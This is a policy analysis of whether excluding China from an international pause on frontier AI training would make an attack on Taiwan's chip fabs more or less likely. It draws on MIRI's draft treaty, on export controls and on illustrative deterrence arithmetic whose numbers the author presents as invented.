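*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt a state to go to war to keep AGI from a rival. Burdette is among the researchers most doubtful that such a war will happen. Others think it quite probable, and no past case is similar enough to settle the disagreement.

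War would also damage China's industry, which still needs Taiwanese chips. The Swedish research institute ISDP (2025) thinks this dependence may make China reluctant to invade. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that China has high youth unemployment and a weak property market, and that corruption scandals have raised doubts about its armed forces. China also has less drastic ways to slow American AI. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets, and it could do so again, though this leverage may weaken as other countries find new suppliers.

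The proposals for reducing the danger would have opposite effects on V. Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable, AI can make it unstoppable* recommends making Taiwan even more important to the world's AI, so that allies would have more reason to defend it. That would raise C, but also V. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building advanced fabs in other countries, which would lower V because an attack on Taiwan would no longer stop America's supply. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect the United States to remain dependent on Taiwan until at least 2030. Before then, China's armed forces face a 2027 deadline to be ready, the Communist Party will hold a congress late that year that may be Xi's last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States will hold presidential elections in 2028. Fabs elsewhere would eventually weaken the deprivation motive, but a Chinese leader who felt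 it strongly would have a reason to attack before they were ready.

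## If a pause coalition had already cut China off

An agreement to halt the AI race could weaken the deprivation motive sooner than new fabs in other countries, but it might create a different danger if China stayed outside it. Suppose the United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other states agreed to stop training more powerful AI models until they knew how to do so safely. Suppose also that China refused to join, and the members responded by no longer supplying it with leading-edge chips or the tools to make them. China would then have less reason to avoid a war, because it would already have lost access to Taiwan's best chips.

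No pause coalition exists as of December 2026. American export controls still let China buy some AI chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* describes rules that cap sales to China at half of what American customers buy and give the US government 25% of the price. Pham and Scholten reported in June that Washington had cleared sales of the H200 to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group that includes Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but its purpose is to secure the supply of chips and AI, not to pause anything. CEPA, a Washington research institute, calls the group's commitments vague and notes that Taiwan was not a founding signatory.

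### The closest design

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley wrote the most detailed plan for a pause, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could cause human extinction.

The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require inspectors to approve runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was still near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times that upper limit. Companies could keep running the models they already had but could do only a little further training on them. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because otherwise companies could build dangerous models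 within the limits.

Inspectors would enforce the limits by controlling the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Anyone who secretly trained on a smaller group would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training. Inspectors would follow new AI chips from the fab to the data center, and a fab they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them. The treaty's governing council could also cap yearly AI chip output at roughly what members needed to replace old chips and expand a little.

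States outside the agreement would face a "presumption of denial" when buying AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members would also need permission to sell these states other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include 28-nanometre ones. Outsiders could still rent computing time in members' monitored data centers, unless members stopped that too. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its AI facilities, but they could not annex territory.

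### A plan that assumes China is a member

Leaving China out would be a large departure from this design. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead the coalition. The two countries would be the council's first members, each with a veto, and inspectors from both would have to approve the larger training runs. According to the draft's notes, no agreement would be viable without both countries. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a council of 15, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including China.

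Scher and colleagues also suggest that Taiwan could accept chip inspectors the way it accepts nuclear inspectors. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement that involves the United States. A similar arrangement for chips wouldn't require anyone to recognise Taiwan as a state. This is sensible if China is on the council, but if China is outside, the other members might see little reason to be so careful about Taiwan's status.

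MIRI would deny chips to countries that refuse to join and wait for the ones they already had to wear out or become obsolete. But it considers the membership of countries with large numbers of AI chips vital, and its claim that outsiders could hardly make modern AI chips assumes that China is inside. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* comes closer to the case of a hostile superpower. It proposes a coalition that could start without either superpower once its members had a fifth of the world's economy and population. Penalties for outsiders would rise in steps to complete economic isolation. The proposal concedes that even this might not stop a superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach.

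There seems to be no published analysis of whether China would be more likely to attack Taiwan if it were left outside a pause coalition. The only way to approach the question is to ask how a cut-off would change each term in P + rW + D − L − C, the sum for comparing attack with waiting. The results are inferences, and their numbers are invented, as before.

### How each term would change

L, China's present supply of Taiwanese chips, would fall to about zero, so the threat of losing it would no longer deter China. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* warned in February 2025 that American restrictions were already weakening this deterrent.

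C, the other costs of war, would also no longer include chip sanctions, because the members couldn't punish an invasion with an embargo that was already in force. Most of C would remain, including military losses and the risk of fighting the United States. However, if the members had also imposed general trade sanctions to make China join, they would have fewer penalties left for an invasion. They could probably impose the remaining ones faster, though, because they would have had practice acting together.

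Scarcity might raise W, the value to China of running the fabs. A country with few advanced chips saves them for its most important uses, so an additional chip is worth more to it than to a country with plenty. Copeland argues that losing American oil in 1941 helped push Japan into war, and a chip cutoff could put similar pressure on China.

But r, China's chance of running captured fabs, would probably fall. In an ordinary war, ASML and the other suppliers would have to decide whether to abandon the fabs. In this scenario they would already be refusing to supply China, and the ban would extend to the fabs it captured. Coalition members might also bomb the fabs if China got them running, since the draft treaty allows attacks on facilities that an outsider is using to develop superintelligence.

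The political value of taking Taiwan, P, is not directly connected to chips, but the coalition could raise it by accident. If the members gave Taiwan a full seat, Beijing could see this as a step towards recognising it as a state. Beijing's fear of losing the island for good is the most dangerous factor in the calculation. The members would therefore do well to keep the informal arrangement that Scher and colleagues suggest, even with China outside the coalition.

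### The example with a cut-off

The earlier example began with a value of −12 for attacking, so China preferred to wait. Now let L fall from 15 to 0 and C from 40 to 35, and leave everything else as it was. The value of attacking rather than waiting becomes

30 + (0.2 × 40) + 5 − 0 − 35 = 8

so China attacks. Three-quarters of the change comes from L. If Taiwan then threatens to destroy the fabs, and Chinese leaders think it 90% likely to do so, r falls to 0.02:

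30 + (0.02 × 40) + 5 − 0 − 35 = 0.8

The threat still removes 7.2 after the cut-off, but this is no longer enough to make waiting the better choice. Even if Chinese leaders were certain that Taiwan would destroy the fabs, the sum would only fall to zero.

The threat offsets rW, the gain China might hope to make by capturing the fabs, but it can't restore L. L deterred China because the fabs supplied it with chips for as long as it left them alone, so attacking meant giving up something it already had. After a cut-off, China gets nothing from the intact fabs, so if they are destroyed it loses only the hope of capturing them.

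These results are sensitive to r and W. If scarcity raised W from 40 to 60, the value of attacking would be 12 without the threat and 1.2 with it, so the threat would reduce that value by more than before. If r were only 0.03, the values would be 1.2 and 0.1, and the threat would hardly matter. The second case seems more realistic for leading-edge fabs, because the suppliers would already be enforcing an embargo. The example therefore mainly shows the damage done by losing L, which doesn't depend on r.

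The members could avoid some of that damage by restricting fewer chips. Much of what remains of L consists of processors for phones, laptops and other goods. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell AI chips from these by features such as their large amount of fast memory, and their draft lets members authorise sales of other advanced chips to outsiders. If such sales kept L at 8, the value of attacking would be 0 without any plan to destroy the fabs. This would deter an attack slightly more than the threat does.

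Letting China keep buying phone chips would somewhat reduce the pressure on it to join the coalition. The coalition would also have to watch for companies trying to adapt the permitted chips for AI. But a pause is meant to prevent dangerous training, and blocking phone chips would do little to help with that.

### Whether Beijing believes that the members have stopped

D, the value to China of depriving its rivals of chips, could fall or rise. If American companies had really stopped training more powerful models, China would gain much less by cutting off their chips. But Chinese leaders might think the pause was a trick to hold China back while American laboratories carried on in secret. They would then lack the chips themselves and believe that their rival was using them to pull ahead.

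In the table, D is 15 if Beijing thinks the members are racing and 0 if it is sure that they have paused. The other numbers are the same as in the cut-off example.

| What Beijing believes | No threat to the fabs | Threat believed at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Not sure (D is 5) | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Members are racing (D is 15) | 18.0 | 10.8 |
| Members have paused (D is 0) | 3.0 | −4.2 |

With these numbers, the threat and a convincing pause together keep China from attacking, but neither does so alone. With the threat in place, China waits if D is below 4.2.

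The second row of the table overstates how well the threat deters an attack, because it treats D as fixed. If the threat raised the chance of cutting America off from 70% to 97%, as in the earlier example of a deprivation attack, D would rise from 15 to nearly 21. The value of attacking would then be about 16.6 with the threat, only slightly less than the 18 without it. This problem disappears when D is zero. A threat to destroy the fabs therefore works far better if Beijing believes the pause is real than if it suspects a race.

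*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) explains why suspicion could be so dangerous. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make a race more likely to end in a war between great powers, since a rival that expected to lose everything would have good reason to attack first. A secret race behind a public pause would alarm a rival at least as much as an open one.

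In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company working with the US government develops AI that can do almost all the work that people do remotely. China fears that the Americans will use it to reach superintelligence, and threatens war unless they stop. To avoid a war that might turn nuclear, the two governments agree to let China check that American AI development is moving slowly. The monitoring falls mostly on the United States because it has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China might also receive some economic benefits or access to older American models.

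The members of a pause coalition could make China the same offer even if it stayed outside. This would be hard to defend to voters, because the members would be letting in inspectors from a country that accepted no inspections in return. But if Beijing feared American AI, the inspections would do more for Taiwan's safety than many weapons. The Chinese government would also have to want them, and its public statements so far give little sign of that fear. If D is already small, verifying the pause can't reduce it by much.

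Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data center with more than about 10,000 H100s, partly from the electricity it uses. Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, but inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between them. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) explained that chips training a large model must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips running a finished model need to exchange very little. Slow connections would therefore make training very inefficient but still allow finished models to run.

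Research is much harder to check. A few hundred people could look for better training methods without a large data center, and Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. The members would also keep their existing chips, so Beijing might worry that they would end the pause suddenly and be far ahead within months. Pham and Scholten put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at 15%. A pause that left this gap in place might reassure Chinese leaders only while they expected the pause to last.

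China might also want the fabs gone for reasons that have little to do with AI. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC* describes a theory that China would become the world's largest chip producer if a war put both Taiwan's and South Korea's chipmakers out of action. This alone is a poor reason to start a war, since Chinese fabs depend on foreign machines and Chinese factories depend on foreign customers. But it means D might stay slightly above zero even if Beijing had no doubts about the pause.

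### Whether the members would destroy the fabs or defend them

A pause would make it easier to believe that the United States would destroy Taiwan's fabs. American companies would need fewer new AI chips if they weren't training larger models, and the council might be limiting production anyway. Scher and colleagues discuss banning the production of AI chips. They decided against it because existing kinds of AI are useful, but note that a country without a chip industry might take a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. A government that agreed could see some advantages in losing the fabs, even if it still considered the loss a setback.

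The members would also have a stronger reason to keep the fabs from China, because people who believe that one reckless AI project could kill everyone will destroy a great deal to stop it. The draft treaty explicitly provides for attacks on AI hardware and cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Scher estimates that only about three factories in the world make the processors for AI chips, so there would be few targets.

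A pause would add less credibility to Taiwan's own threat to destroy the fabs. It would change how much American AI companies would lose without them, but most of Taiwan's reasons to hesitate would remain.

The same change that makes destruction more believable could weaken the defence of Taiwan. If the United States needs the fabs less, it has less reason to fight for them, and C falls. Suppose Chinese leaders raise their estimate of the chance that the threat will be carried out from 50% to 90%. In the cut-off example, the value of attacking then falls by 3.2, from 4 to 0.8. If C fell by more than 3.2, Taiwan would be less safe, even though the threat had become more believable.

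It isn't certain that C would fall. The members would strongly want to keep the fabs out of China's hands, and defending Taiwan is one way to do that, but bombing the fabs would be easier. The draft treaty's article on force also doesn't oblige members to defend one another. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance against a common danger, and explicitly contrasts such alliances with mutual defence pacts like NATO. Here the danger is superintelligence, which a member could fight without defending Taiwan. If the United States wanted to reassure Taiwan, it would have to make a separate promise.

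### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

In practice, smugglers would still get some chips into China. If those chips were worth 3 to China, the value of attacking would fall from 8 to 5, or from 0.8 to −2.2 with the threat, because a war would end that supply. Smuggling would therefore make an invasion slightly less likely. The coalition would still try to stop it, because smuggled chips could be used for the training the pause was meant to prevent. It would probably stop more smuggling than today's controls do, since inspectors would track each new chip from the fab onwards.

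Renting chips to Chinese companies would have the same benefit without most of the danger. Under the draft treaty, the companies could keep using AI chips in members' data centers, where inspectors would check that they weren't training banned models. The members could cut off access at once if China attacked, so China would have something to lose. Beijing might not want its companies to depend on computers that a hostile coalition could switch off, but a company short of chips would probably accept.

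China's own chips would matter more in the long run. Stratechery argues that Huawei's 7-nanometre chips are more useful than their age suggests. For running finished models, memory speed often matters more than processor speed, and China can make up for inefficient chips by building more data centers and power stations. As China's chip industry grew, W would fall and r would rise. If W halved to 20 and r doubled to 0.4, rW would still be 8 and the temptation to seize the fabs would be unchanged.

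A larger domestic supply could also make China more patient. China would keep going while the coalition's members were paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Few governments attack a paused rival while they are overtaking it, especially when an attack might lead the rival to resume. In the sum, this advantage belongs beside L, as something China would get by waiting. If it were worth 5, the value of attacking would be 3 without the threat and −4.2 with it.

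That would not reassure the coalition much, because it would have paused while China kept building the AI it feared. Its members would then have to choose between ending the pause and using force against Chinese data centers. Attacking them would be far more dangerous than bombing Iran's nuclear sites, because China has nuclear weapons. A pause without China may well be more likely to provoke a coalition attack on China than a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

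### A promise to restore the supply

The members could also offer China renewed access to chips as a reward. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. China would regain access by accepting these rules. If Chinese leaders expected this, L would rise before any chips arrived, because attacking Taiwan would mean giving up the chance to get them.

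Suppose full access would again be worth 15 to China, and its leaders see a 60% chance of getting it if they keep the peace. L is then 9, and the value of attacking falls from 8 to −1, even without a threat to destroy the fabs. With the threat, it is −8.2. But at a 50% chance, L is only 7.5, and the promise alone isn't quite enough to deter an attack. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether Beijing believes the promise and how much it dislikes the conditions.

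Recent American policy would not make such a promise easier to believe. Pham and Scholten point out that the Trump administration lifted its restrictions on chip design software in July 2025 and later eased the rules on AI chips. Chinese leaders could reasonably expect a later president to reverse any of these changes. A coalition of many states might keep its promise more reliably than one president, since no single member could easily change the terms.

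The conditions are a bigger obstacle. Under the draft treaty, members could buy AI chips from one another quite freely, but the council would have to agree unanimously to any sale of the equipment for making them. The treaty would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips. China would therefore get foreign chips in return for giving up much of its effort to do without them. A country that later left would have 12 months to hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or to make them permanently unusable. These terms would be very good for deterrence, because China would again depend on Taiwan's chips and have a great deal to lose, but Beijing has spent years trying to escape that dependence.

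Besides chips, China would gain a veto as a member of the council, and its inspectors could check whether American companies had stopped training. Membership would therefore raise L and lower D at once, which no threat to the fabs can do. The members could make the offer more attractive by relaxing the limits on China's chip industry, but this would leave them somewhat less safe if China later broke the agreement.

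MIRI has an encouraging example of enemies working together, which happens to involve the two sides of the dispute over Taiwan. In the 1930s the Nationalists and the Communists suspended the Chinese civil war to fight Japan. They mistrusted each other throughout and were clashing again within a few years of Japan's invasion. After Japan's defeat they resumed the civil war, and the Nationalists ended up on Taiwan. Fear of superintelligence might likewise persuade Beijing to leave the island alone while the pause lasted, but it would not settle who should govern Taiwan.
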